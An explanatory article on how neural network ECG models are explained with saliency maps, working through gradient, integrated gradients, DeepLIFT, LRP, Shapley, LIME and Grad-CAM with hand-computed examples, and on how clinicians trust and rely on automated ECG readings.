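# Saliency maps and other explanations of neural network ECG models, and their effect on clinicians' trust

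## What does a neural network read in an ECG, and what would it mean to explain it?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin over about ten seconds. It is cheap and painless, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, rhythm disturbances and many other conditions. Computer programs have produced preliminary readings of ECGs for decades. More recently, researchers have trained deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, to do the same work and to detect conditions that doctors cannot find on an ECG. These AI-ECG models take in a recording and output a diagnosis, a measurement or a risk, but no explanation. Many research groups therefore publish their model with a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is a picture of the ECG with colours marking the leads and the parts of the waveform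 that supposedly drove the prediction. They hope that doctors who can see the basis for a prediction will know when to believe it.

### The tracing

A standard ECG has twelve leads, or views of the heart, each plotting the voltage between two points on the body against time. *Electrocardiography* (Cascino and Shea, 2026) describes six limb leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) that view the heart in a vertical plane and six chest leads (V1 to V6) that view it in a horizontal one. The limb leads overlap heavily because all six come from the same three electrodes. Lead III is lead II minus lead I, and aVF is lead II minus half of lead I. Two limb leads and the six chest leads therefore hold all the information in the twelve. Because a network can draw the same information from different leads, colour on lead III in a heatmap does not mean that lead III had something the others lacked.

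Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The trace rises when electrical activation travels towards a lead's positive electrode and falls when it travels away. Cascino and Shea give these normal findings for adults:

| Part of the tracing | What happens in the heart | Normal finding |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | The atria (upper chambers) activate | Upright in most leads except aVR |
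| PR interval | Time from the start of atrial activation to the start of ventricular activation | 0.10 to 0.20 seconds |
| QRS complex | The ventricles (lower, pumping chambers) activate | 0.07 to 0.10 seconds |
| ST segment | Activation of the ventricles is complete | Level with the baseline or slightly off it |
| T wave | The ventricles recover electrically | Smooth and rounded, usually pointing the same way as the QRS complex |
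| QT interval | Time from the start of ventricular activation to the end of recovery | 0.35 to 0.45 seconds in men and 0.36 to 0.46 in women, after correction for heart rate |

Many diagnoses depend on a change in one of these features. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire too fast and chaotically to produce real P waves, and only some of the impulses reach the ventricles. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, describes the hallmark as narrow QRS complexes at completely irregular intervals with no distinct P waves. In bundle branch block, one of the two main pathways carrying the impulse into the ventricles fails, so one ventricle activates late and the QRS complex widens to 0.12 seconds or more.

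The sign of a heart attack that doctors look for most urgently is a raised ST segment. According to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a statement by the main cardiology societies, ST elevation in one region of the heart generally reflects a blocked coronary artery that needs reopening at once. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (2026) summarises the previous edition's threshold as 1 mm (0.1 millivolts) of new elevation in two neighbouring leads, with higher thresholds in V2 and V3 that vary with age and sex. Some blocked arteries produce no ST elevation, and Cascino and Shea list other causes of it, including inflammation of the sac around the heart and high potassium in the blood. The diagnosis can therefore remain uncertain even when a heatmap correctly highlights a raised ST segment.

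### Written rules and learned weights

The older kind of ECG software works much as a methodical doctor would. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes a widely used example, on the market since 1980. The program first finds every QRS complex by summing a filtered signal across all twelve leads and registering a beat when the sum crosses a threshold. It groups beats of the same shape, picks the group most informative about normal conduction, and builds from it a median beat, a single representative heartbeat for each lead in which every point is the middle value of the aligned beats at that instant. If five beats have values of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 at the same instant, the median is 10 and the average is 26, so one noisy beat does little damage. The program then marks where the P wave, QRS complex and T wave begin and end, and measures the height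 and duration of each wave. Only after that does it apply its diagnostic criteria, which fill more than a hundred pages of the guide. (Even this program has an optional tool for suspected heart attacks that uses a neural network.)

A doctor who doubts such a reading can retrace it. If the printout lists bundle branch block, for example, the doctor can measure the QRS complex and compare it with the written limit.

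A neural network offers no such route. Its input is the raw recording: at 500 samples per second, ten seconds of twelve leads come to 10 × 500 × 12 = 60,000 numbers. A QRS complex of 0.12 seconds occupies 60 consecutive samples in each lead, but nothing in the input marks where it starts. The commonest design for ECGs has been the convolutional network, whose basic part is a filter, a short block of weights that slides along the recording. In a simple version, the output of one filter at time t is

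y(t) = f( b + Σ w(l, j) · x(l, t + j) ),

where x(l, t + j) is the voltage in lead l at a sample near t, w(l, j) is the weight the filter gives to that voltage, b is a constant, the sum runs over all leads and over the width of the filter, and f is a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A filter seven samples wide covers about 14 milliseconds, enough for a steep slope or a notch. Further layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so that later layers combine information from whole beats and eventually from the whole recording. The last layer turns the result into a probability.

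The weights start out random. During training, a computer compares the network's output for each ECG with the correct label and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, sometimes over millions of recordings. Training produces a set of filters that together predict the label. No single weight represents QRS duration, and the network may never compute it in a form a cardiologist would recognise.

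Engineers also change the recording before the network receives it, so a heatmap can highlight only what remains after those changes. In *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026) describe the usual steps as filtering out slow drift and electrical noise, and resampling to a common rate, often 200 or 250 samples per second. At 250 samples per second, the 60,000 numbers become 30,000. Some teams supply only a median beat. This shows the waveform clearly but discards the spacing between beats, which is half of the evidence for atrial fibrillation.

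Reviewers disagree about which design now dominates. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz say it is the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) finds that convolutional networks still do. Neither design comes with a written criterion that a doctor could look up.

### How doctors treat the readings they already get

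Records from the older software give some idea of how doctors treat automated readings. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 readings by the GE program at one Los Angeles hospital with the final reports that 104 physicians signed between 2011 and 2023. The physicians changed the text in 31.3% of cases. They deleted "anterior infarct", which means a heart attack in the heart's front wall, from 44.6% of the reports in which the program had included it, and they added "prolonged QT interval" to 2,565 reports that lacked it.

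The 31.3% includes correct readings that physicians merely reworded and leaves out wrong ones they signed unchanged, so it is not an error rate. Physicians modified 42.2% of readings in 2011 and 2012 but only 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that newer versions of the software may be the reason, but the same fall would occur if physicians had become readier to accept the software's readings, and the study could not adjust for staff turnover or changing hospital practice. The rate also varied with experience, though not steadily: physicians with less than 15 years of practice changed 24.7% of readings, those with 16 to 23 years 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years 28.4%. Eight physicians supplied half of all the readings, so their individual habits may strongly affect these figures.

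Studies that check the readings against an expert's judgement measure error more directly. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) reports 193 misread recordings among 526 patients, more than a third, and some of those contained both a missed finding and a false one. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish study of primary care, is more informative because it followed the errors through to treatment. The software had labelled 988 patients with atrial fibrillation or the related rhythm atrial flutter, and the label was wrong in 89. The doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients were given anticoagulants without a good reason. These drugs prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The numbers are small and come from one region and one program. Still, the doctors could have seen the evidence against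 the label on the tracing, which suggests that doctors do not always check a machine's reading even when they can.

### Signs a doctor can check and signs no doctor can

Rhythm is the clearest example of a task where the doctor can check the network's answer. If the network outputs atrial fibrillation, the doctor can look for P waves and judge whether the beats are irregular. A heatmap here directs the doctor to parts of the trace, and a doctor who finds it unhelpful can ignore it and read the ECG.

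In other tasks, doctors have no known sign to look for in the ECG. The best-known example is detecting a low ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, which doctors normally measure by ultrasound. In 2019, as Shaulian and colleagues recount, Attia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on ECGs from more than 44,000 patients, using ultrasound results as labels, to identify people with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. On more than 52,000 other patients, it reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. This means the network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it 93% of the time. Shaulian and colleagues conclude that the ECG contains information about the heart that a human reader cannot extract.

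Suppose the heatmap for such a prediction colours the QRS complex. The doctor learns where the network's evidence supposedly lies, but not what was abnormal about the QRS complex, and has no textbook sign to compare it with. To check the prediction, the doctor needs an ultrasound scan. Even a normal scan may not settle the matter at once, since patients whom the network flagged despite a normal ejection fraction were more likely than others to develop a weak ventricle later.

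Some tasks, such as detecting high potassium, fall in between. High potassium can make T waves tall and peaked, but this sign may be missing even when the level is dangerous. A network that Galloway and colleagues trained in 2019 detected high potassium from leads I and II alone with an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.883. A doctor could judge whether its heatmap made sense for a patient with peaked T waves, but if the patient had none, the heatmap would be as hard to judge as one for ejection fraction.

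### What counts as an explanation

An explanation may concern one prediction or the whole model. A heatmap over a patient's ECG concerns one prediction, and assigns each point of the recording an importance for that prediction. An explanation of the whole model would describe what the network responds to across all patients, for instance that its output for bundle branch block rises as the QRS complex widens. Averaging heatmaps over thousands of patients is one attempt to find such general rules, but an average can hide that the network uses different evidence in different patients.

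Any explanation can succeed or fail in two separate ways. *Plausibility* is how well it agrees with what clinicians know about the disease, and *faithfulness* is how well it reflects what the network used. A heatmap for atrial fibrillation might colour the short stretch before each QRS complex, where the P wave would normally be. Any cardiologist would find that plausible, but the network may have used only the irregular spacing of the beats, in which case the map is unfaithful. A faithful map can also be implausible. If a network had learned to recognise a particular cardiac ward's recording machine by its electrical noise, a faithful map might colour the flat stretches between beats, which cardiologists would find implausible.

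Clinicians can judge by eye whether a saliency map is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful to the network requires experiments on the network, such as altering the coloured parts of the ECG and checking whether the output changes. Attribution methods such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients calculate the colours, and these methods rely on assumptions of their own.

The effect on doctors needs a similar distinction, between trust and reliance. *Trust* is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they believe in a system. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following the system's advice. A tired doctor may sign a reading without much faith in it, and a doctor who reports great confidence in a network may still overrule it. More reliance is good only when the advice is right. The Swedish doctors who let a false diagnosis stand showed *overreliance*, or automation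 bias, regardless of how much they trusted the system.

### Three hopes for heatmaps

Researchers hope that heatmaps will let them check a model before anyone uses it on patients. If the colours fall where cardiologists would expect, developers take this as a sign that the network has learned to recognise the disease. If the colours fall elsewhere, developers suspect a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The value of this check depends on how faithful the maps are to what the network uses, because developers may trust a network that has learned the wrong thing if its map is unfaithful.

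At the bedside the hope is that a doctor will catch individual errors: the network outputs a heart attack, the colours sit on a burst of muscle noise, and the doctor discards the result. For this to work, the heatmaps of wrong predictions have to look different from those of right ones, and the doctor has to notice the difference. If wrong predictions come with equally sensible-looking maps, the colours could make matters worse by lending an error the appearance of a reason. (Some researchers doubt that doctors need an explanation at all if the model has proved accurate in trials.)

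The most ambitious hope is that heatmaps will reveal ECG signs that nobody has described. If networks can detect a weak ventricle on an ECG and cardiologists cannot, a heatmap might show cardiologists where to look. A researcher seeking a new sign wants a map that disagrees with the textbooks, but a network that relies on a shortcut would also produce one. Distinguishing the two requires evidence beyond the map, such as whether the pattern still predicts the disease at a hospital with different machines and patients.

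## How is a heatmap computed from an ECG network?

To colour an ECG, a program needs a number for each of the 60,000 voltages in a ten-second recording. The network outputs only one score per diagnosis, so an attribution method calculates these numbers by either working backwards from that score to the voltages or changing the voltages and recording how the score changes. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran eleven such methods on ECG networks in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*. Each method defines a voltage's importance differently, so two correctly implemented methods can colour the same ECG differently.

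In the formulas below, S(x) is the network's score for one diagnosis and x(l, t) is the voltage in lead l at time t. A network that detects many diagnoses has a separate map for each. Two imaginary scores, simple enough to work out by hand, show how the methods differ:

- The *capped score* depends on one sign, the ST elevation x in millimetres. It equals x up to 1 mm and stays at 1 above that. The patient has x = 2, so the score is 1.
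- The *product score* depends on two signs: x₁ mm of ST elevation in one lead, and x₂ mm of reciprocal depression, which is a lowered ST segment in a lead that views the heart from the opposite side. The score is x₁ × x₂, so it is zero unless both signs are present. The patient has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the score is 2.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient measures how much the score would change if one voltage changed very slightly and all the others stayed the same:

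G(l, t) = ∂S / ∂x(l, t).

A computer calculates all 60,000 values in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure, but to calculate how each weight affects the error rather than how each voltage affects the score. ECG papers often call this method Saliency and use colour to show the absolute value of G.

For the capped score at x = 2, the gradient is 0, because a slightly higher or lower ST segment would leave the score at 1. The ST elevation therefore gets no colour, even though it is the only reason for the score. This problem, known as saturation, can arise wherever the evidence is very strong, so a markedly raised ST segment may get less colour than a borderline one.

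For the product score, the gradient is 1 for the ST elevation and 2 for the reciprocal depression, so the heatmap colours the depression more strongly even though it is the smaller of the two signs. This correctly shows the score's sensitivity, since another 0.1 mm of depression would add 0.2 to the score and another 0.1 mm of elevation would add only 0.1. A doctor who takes strong colour to mean strong evidence would misread the heatmap.

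Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested a reason: the gradient can change sharply between two inputs that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to make n copies of the input, add different random noise to each, and average the gradient maps:

SmoothGrad(l, t) = (1/n) Σ G(l, t) computed at x + noise.

On photographs, they found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. That noise level may be too high for ECGs. If a recording spans 2 millivolts, 10% noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, twice the 0.1 millivolts of ST elevation that doctors look for in most leads. The average would then describe how the network responds to very poor recordings. Weaker noise does not fix saturation. If the noise in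 the capped example has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, it almost never brings the ST elevation from 2 mm to below 1 mm, so the averaged gradient stays at 0.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the voltage itself gives

A(l, t) = x(l, t) × ∂S / ∂x(l, t).

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives that input's exact contribution when the score is linear. If the score were w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradients would be the weights w₁ and w₂, and the contributions would be w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. A neural network is not linear, so the product only approximates each voltage's contribution. It would be exact if the score changed in a straight line between a zero signal and the patient's ECG, with the slope that the network has at that ECG.

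The approximation fails on both examples. For the capped score, it gives 2 × 0 = 0. For the product score, it gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the ST elevation and 1 × 2 = 2 for the reciprocal depression. These add up to 4, but the score is only 2.

Multiplying by the input also hides any part of the input whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball in a picture where black is stored as 0. The ball can never appear on the map, even if the network recognised it perfectly. The same problem arises with atrial fibrillation on an ECG, because one of its signs is the absence of P waves. Where the trace lies at zero, the map is blank, however much the network relies on that flat stretch. Multiplication also gives tall waves more weight. In *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), maps from methods that multiply by the input followed the height of the heartbeat for all four diagnoses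 tested, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad spread the colour more evenly.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by following the score from a reference signal to the patient's ECG. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

IG(l, t) = [x(l, t) − x′(l, t)] × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(l, t) dα,

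where x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference is a flat line. At α = 0 the network receives the flat line, at α = 0.5 it receives the patient's ECG with every wave at half height, and at α = 1 it receives the real ECG. The computer calculates the gradient at each stage, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the full difference between ECG and reference. Sundararajan and colleagues put the cost at 20 to 300 runs of the network, where the plain gradient needs one.

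In the capped example, the ST elevation grows from 0 to 2 mm. The gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the 2 mm change gives 1, so the ST elevation now receives the whole score.

In the product example, the ST elevation at stage α is 2α and the depression is α. The gradient for the elevation equals the size of the depression, α, which averages 0.5 over the path. Multiplying this by the elevation's full size, 2, gives the elevation a value of 1. The gradient for the depression equals the size of the elevation, 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying this by the depression's full size, 1, also gives a value of 1. The two values add up to the score of 2. The values always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

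A complete attribution can still leave out how the signs combine. A different network, whose score is x₁/2 + x₂, also gives 2 for the same patient, and integrated gradients again assigns 1 to each sign. If the reciprocal depression vanished, this network's score would fall to 1, while the product score would fall to 0. The two heatmaps are identical even though one network requires both signs and the other responds to either, because a map with one colour per point cannot show that both signs are needed together. Gradient times input has the same limitation. It assigns 2 to each sign for the product score, which makes them look like two separate pieces of evidence.

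### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT also compares the ECG with a reference, but does so in a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replace each gradient inside the network with a ratio of differences:

m = (change in a unit's output) / (change in its input),

where both changes are measured between the reference and the patient's ECG. This is the method's basic version, the Rescale rule. Multiplying the ratios along each path from the score back to a voltage, adding up the paths, and multiplying the sum by the voltage's own difference from the reference gives that voltage's contribution. As with integrated gradients, the contributions add up to S(x) − S(x′).

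A network could compute the capped score in three steps: h = 1 − x, then r = h or 0, whichever is larger, then S = 1 − r. For a flat ST segment, h = 1, r = 1 and S = 0. For the patient, h = −1, r = 0 and S = 1. Dividing each step's change in output by its change in input gives −2/2 = −1, −1/−2 = 0.5 and 1/−1 = −1. These ratios multiply to 0.5, and multiplying that by the 2 mm difference gives 1. The plain gradient is 0 because the gradient of the middle step is 0 at the patient's value.

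Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score itself and passes it down the network as a fixed sum. Each unit k divides its relevance R among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

R(i) = Σₖ [ a(i) w(i, k) / Σⱼ a(j) w(j, k) ] × R(k),

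where a(i) is the output of unit i and w(i, k) is the weight of its connection to unit k. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 received +3 from one unit below it and −1 from another, a total of 2. The first unit gets 3/2 = 1.5 and the second −1/2 = −0.5. Positive relevance marks evidence for the diagnosis and negative relevance marks evidence against it. If the total in the denominator comes close to zero, the shares become enormous, so programs usually add a small constant to it.

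Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Many rules satisfy this requirement, so a paper that reports "LRP" without stating the rule has not specified its maps. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rule, apart from that small constant, gives the same map as gradient times input up to a scaling factor. It then gives 0 for the capped score. DeepLIFT can also reduce to gradient times input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes this for a zero reference and activation functions that turn zero into zero. The network must also have no constant terms. The capped score computed above has two, both 1, so DeepLIFT gives a different answer for it.

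Sundararajan and colleagues object to both methods because their maps depend on how a network is wired. Two networks could give the same score for every possible ECG and still get different maps if their inner layers differ. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains this difference by showing that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. DeepLIFT is faster than integrated gradients, though, which matters to someone who wants maps for a million ECGs.

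### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are parts of the ECG. Imagine adding the parts one at a time to an empty recording and noting how much the score changes when each arrives. The change depends on which parts came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. For part i among n parts,

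φ(i) = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ],

where C runs over all combinations of the other parts, |C| is the number of parts in C, and v(C) is the score when only the parts in C are present.

The capped score has one part, which receives 1. The product example has two possible orders. If the ST elevation is added first, it contributes 0 because the depression is still missing, and the depression then contributes 2. In the other order, the depression contributes 0 and the ST elevation contributes 2. Each sign averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

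Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different results for the same network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. An ECG network would behave this way if it needed two signs and the weaker one limited its score. Integrated gradients assigns the full score of 1 to the weaker sign and nothing to the stronger, because the stronger sign never limits the score at any point on the path. Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally, while Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties. The two proofs start from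 different requirements, so mathematics alone cannot determine which map a cardiologist should see.

Shapley values can be calculated exactly only when the ECG is divided into a few parts. Twelve leads have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, but 60,000 separate voltages have far too many for any computer to evaluate. Lundberg and Lee's approximations, called SHAP, include Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to combine Shapley values for small pieces of the network.

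A network also needs some voltage where a part of the ECG is "missing". The usual shortcut is to fill the gap with values from other recordings, which wrongly treats the parts of an ECG as independent. Lead III always equals lead II minus lead I, so replacing only lead II with another patient's produces a recording that no heart could generate. The average then includes the network's responses to these impossible ECGs.

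### Masking a segment, and LIME

The most direct method is to remove a piece of the ECG and measure how far the score falls:

D(segment) = S(x) − S(x with the segment masked).

de Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining End-to-End ECG Automated Diagnosis Using Contextual Features*, apply this idea to the intervals and segments that cardiologists already use. They add noise to one, such as the PR interval, and measure the effect on the diagnosis. The result is a short list of named features instead of thousands of coloured points.

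Flattening the ST elevation lowers the capped score from 1 to 0, so D = 1. In the product example, flattening either sign lowers the score from 2 to 0, so D = 2 for each. Masking fails when evidence is duplicated. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network whose output reaches its maximum when either of two inputs is present. If both are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Since ECG leads share much of their information, masking one lead at a time could often produce this error. The choice of filler also affects the result, because a flat line in the middle of a beat creates two abrupt steps that the network may mistake for signals from the heart.

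LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks many segments at random and looks for a simple formula that imitates the results. The program divides the ECG into M segments and creates a large number of altered copies, each described by a list z of ones (segment kept) and zeros (segment masked). It runs the network on all of them. Then it fits

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

to the network's scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, usually with a penalty that keeps the formula simple. The fitted numbers φ₁ to φ_M become the colours.

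Of the four possible copies, the product score is 2 for the one with both signs and 0 for the other three. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit is φ₁ = φ₂ = 1 with a constant of −0.5. This formula is off by 0.5 for every copy. For the full ECG, for example, it predicts 1.5 instead of 2. These errors suggest that the two signs affect the score jointly, but the heatmap shows only φ₁ and φ₂, which are both 1.

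LIME chooses its on-off patterns at random, even though neighbouring samples of an ECG depend on one another. *B-LIME* (Abdullah, Zahid and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by splitting the recording into heartbeats and generating the altered copies by resampling.

The methods described so far give these results for the two examples, with a zero reference where one is needed:

| Method | What the number measures | Capped score (true value 1) | Product score (true value 2) |
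|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Effect of a tiny change in voltage | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| SmoothGrad, weak noise | The same, averaged over noisy copies | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | Contribution if the network were linear | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the rise in score from the reference | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| DeepLIFT | The same, calculated layer by layer | 1 | Depends on the layers |
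| LRP, original rule | Share of the score handed down from layer to layer | 0 | Depends on the layers |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the sign | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Masking | Fall in score when the sign is removed | 1 | 2 and 2 |
| LIME, equal weights | Slope of the best additive imitation | 1 | 1 and 1 |

### Grad-CAM and its single strip

Grad-CAM is missing from the table because it scores the output of a late layer rather than the voltages. It then stretches the result over the ECG. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024) describes Grad-CAM as the most popular method in ECG research.

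A late convolutional layer contains many filters, each of which responds to some learned pattern. The response of filter k over time is its feature map, Aₖ(t). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who developed the method for photographs in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate how strongly each feature map supports the diagnosis by averaging the gradient over its T positions:

αₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂S / ∂Aₖ(t).

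They then add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero:

L(t) = max( 0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(t) ).

The last step stretches L to the length of the original input. A high value means patterns supporting the diagnosis occurred around that time. Setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the diagnosis, so a Grad-CAM map cannot show, for example, that clear P waves lowered a score for atrial fibrillation.

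The Grad-CAM map L(t) varies with time but not with lead. In an ordinary one-dimensional network, each filter in the first layer combines the voltages of all twelve leads into a single series over time. Every later layer works on such series, so the last layer's output doesn't show which lead a pattern came from. A figure that prints the map over twelve leads repeats the same map on each one. A red ST segment in V2 therefore means only that something at that moment affected the network's output, and it may have been in another lead, such as aVL.

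Some networks keep the leads separate for longer. *ECG-SMART-NET* (Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for detecting blocked coronary arteries. Its early filters slide along each lead separately, and the last block of these filters produces a grid of 12 leads by 13 time cells. The next layer merges the leads into a single row of 13 cells. Grad-CAM would give a separate strip for each lead if applied before this merge, and one shared strip if applied after it. Other teams give the network an image of the ECG. In *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the program draws the twelve leads as stacked traces, so the Grad-CAM map has a vertical dimension as well. A coloured patch can then mark a single lead, unless it is tall enough to cover two neighbouring traces.

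The strip is also coarse. ECG-SMART-NET takes a median beat of 400 samples (0.8 seconds) per lead. Its layers halve this five times, to 13 positions, so each cell covers about 62 milliseconds. In Ryu, Lee and colleagues' *CoAt-Mixer* (2023), a study of thickened heart muscle, the average QRS complex lasted 87 to 101 milliseconds, depending on the patient group. One or two cells would cover it, which is too few to distinguish a notch at its start from a slur at its end.

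Longer recordings and lower sampling rates can make the heatmap coarser. The same sequence of layers would turn ten seconds at 250 samples per second into 79 cells of about 128 milliseconds each, longer than a normal QRS complex. Even if the ten seconds were divided into 125 cells, each would cover 80 milliseconds. The stretching step hides this coarseness by blending neighbouring cells smoothly, so the finished map looks much more detailed than the values it was computed from.

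A cell's value may depend on parts of the ECG outside that cell. Each layer combines neighbouring positions from the layer below, so the stretch of ECG that can influence one cell grows with depth. With the filter widths that Riek and colleagues list, this stretch reaches 435 samples, which is longer than the 400-sample beat. The nearest samples usually have the most influence, but a cell over the ST segment could in principle be red because of the P wave.

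Selvaraju and colleagues offer a finer version, Guided Grad-CAM. It multiplies the stretched map by guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. This gradient is computed for every lead, so multiplying by it restores differences between leads. Grad-CAM contributes only a coarse window in time, so all the detail comes from guided backpropagation.

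Transformers have no late convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM needs adapting. Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, trained a convolutional network and a transformer on more than a million ECGs to recognise 77 conditions. To apply Grad-CAM to the transformer, they rearranged the outputs of its last attention layer into a time series and treated it as a set of feature maps. They also ran LIME on both networks.

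### Choosing a reference ECG

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all compare the ECG with a reference input. For photographs, the reference is usually a black image. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) proposes using a resting ECG rather than a flat line, the obvious equivalent of a black image. It argues that a flat line does not represent any normal state of the heart, and that doctors read ECGs by looking for departures from a normal tracing.

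The choice of baseline affects which parts of the ECG can be coloured. Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation has 0 millivolts where a P wave should be. If the baseline is a flat line, the ECG and the baseline don't differ there, so the missing wave gets no colour. If the baseline is a normal beat with a P wave of 0.1 millivolts, the difference is −0.1 millivolts, and integrated gradients can colour the gap. But any part of the ECG that exactly matches the normal beat then gets no colour, even if the network relied on that part being normal.

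A reference with waves has to line up with the patient's waves. If its QRS complexes come 100 milliseconds early, subtracting it creates large false differences at both its own QRS complex and the patient's. Getnet and colleagues shift the reference by up to one heartbeat to the position where the two signals match best, but no single shift can align every beat of an irregular rhythm. Their method suits their task of recognising physical activity from wearable sensors, because the same person can supply a resting ECG. If a hospital patient has no earlier recording, the developer would have to use an average beat from other people.

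Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's score for the reference is close to zero. If it isn't, the map explains the difference between two substantial scores. Developers should also check what voltage an input of zero represents. For example, Riek and colleagues rescale each lead to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an input of zero is the lead's average voltage, which may lie above or below the electrical baseline. Rescaling also affects plain gradients, because one unit then corresponds to fewer millivolts in a lead with small waves than in a lead with large ones.

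### From scores to colours

The sign of a gradient is easy to misread on an ECG. In a network that detects heart attacks, the gradient is positive at ST elevation because a higher voltage would raise the score. At reciprocal depression, which is also evidence for a heart attack, the gradient is negative because a lower voltage would raise the score. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the value at the depression positive, because the voltage there is also negative.

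Many developers avoid the problem by colouring absolute values, as Wagner and colleagues do. This suits the plain gradient, but with a method such as LRP it gives evidence for and against the diagnosis the same colour. A signed map shows them in different colours, often red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. Suh and colleagues tried both options for each method and found that absolute values worked better for most, while Grad-CAM, LIME and Kernel SHAP did better with signed scores.

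Smoothing makes a map easier to read but removes detail. Riek and colleagues average the absolute gradient over windows of 40 milliseconds, the width of one small square on ECG paper. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. If two neighbouring points score +1 and −1, their average is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 1.

Developers must also decide whether to show the full recording or a single beat. Riek and colleagues give the network a median beat, so the map can only concern the shape of the beat. Wagner and colleagues give the network 2.5 seconds of ECG at 100 samples per second. To combine the maps afterwards, they cut out the stretch from 300 milliseconds before to 500 milliseconds after each R peak, the tall spike of the QRS complex, and merge the stretches into one beat. Their network can use the rhythm, but the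 combined map shows only where in an average beat the scores were high. If a single premature beat caused the prediction, averaging it with the normal beats around it makes its highlighting fainter.

Wagner and colleagues also calculate an average score for each named part of the beat. A second network estimates, for every sample, the probability p(l, t, s) that it belongs to segment s. The score for segment s in lead l is then

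Σₜ a(l, t) p(l, t, s) / Σₜ p(l, t, s),

where a(l, t) is the attribution. The division stops a long segment from winning simply because it contains more samples. It also means that a very short segment with one high value can outrank a long one that contributed more in total.

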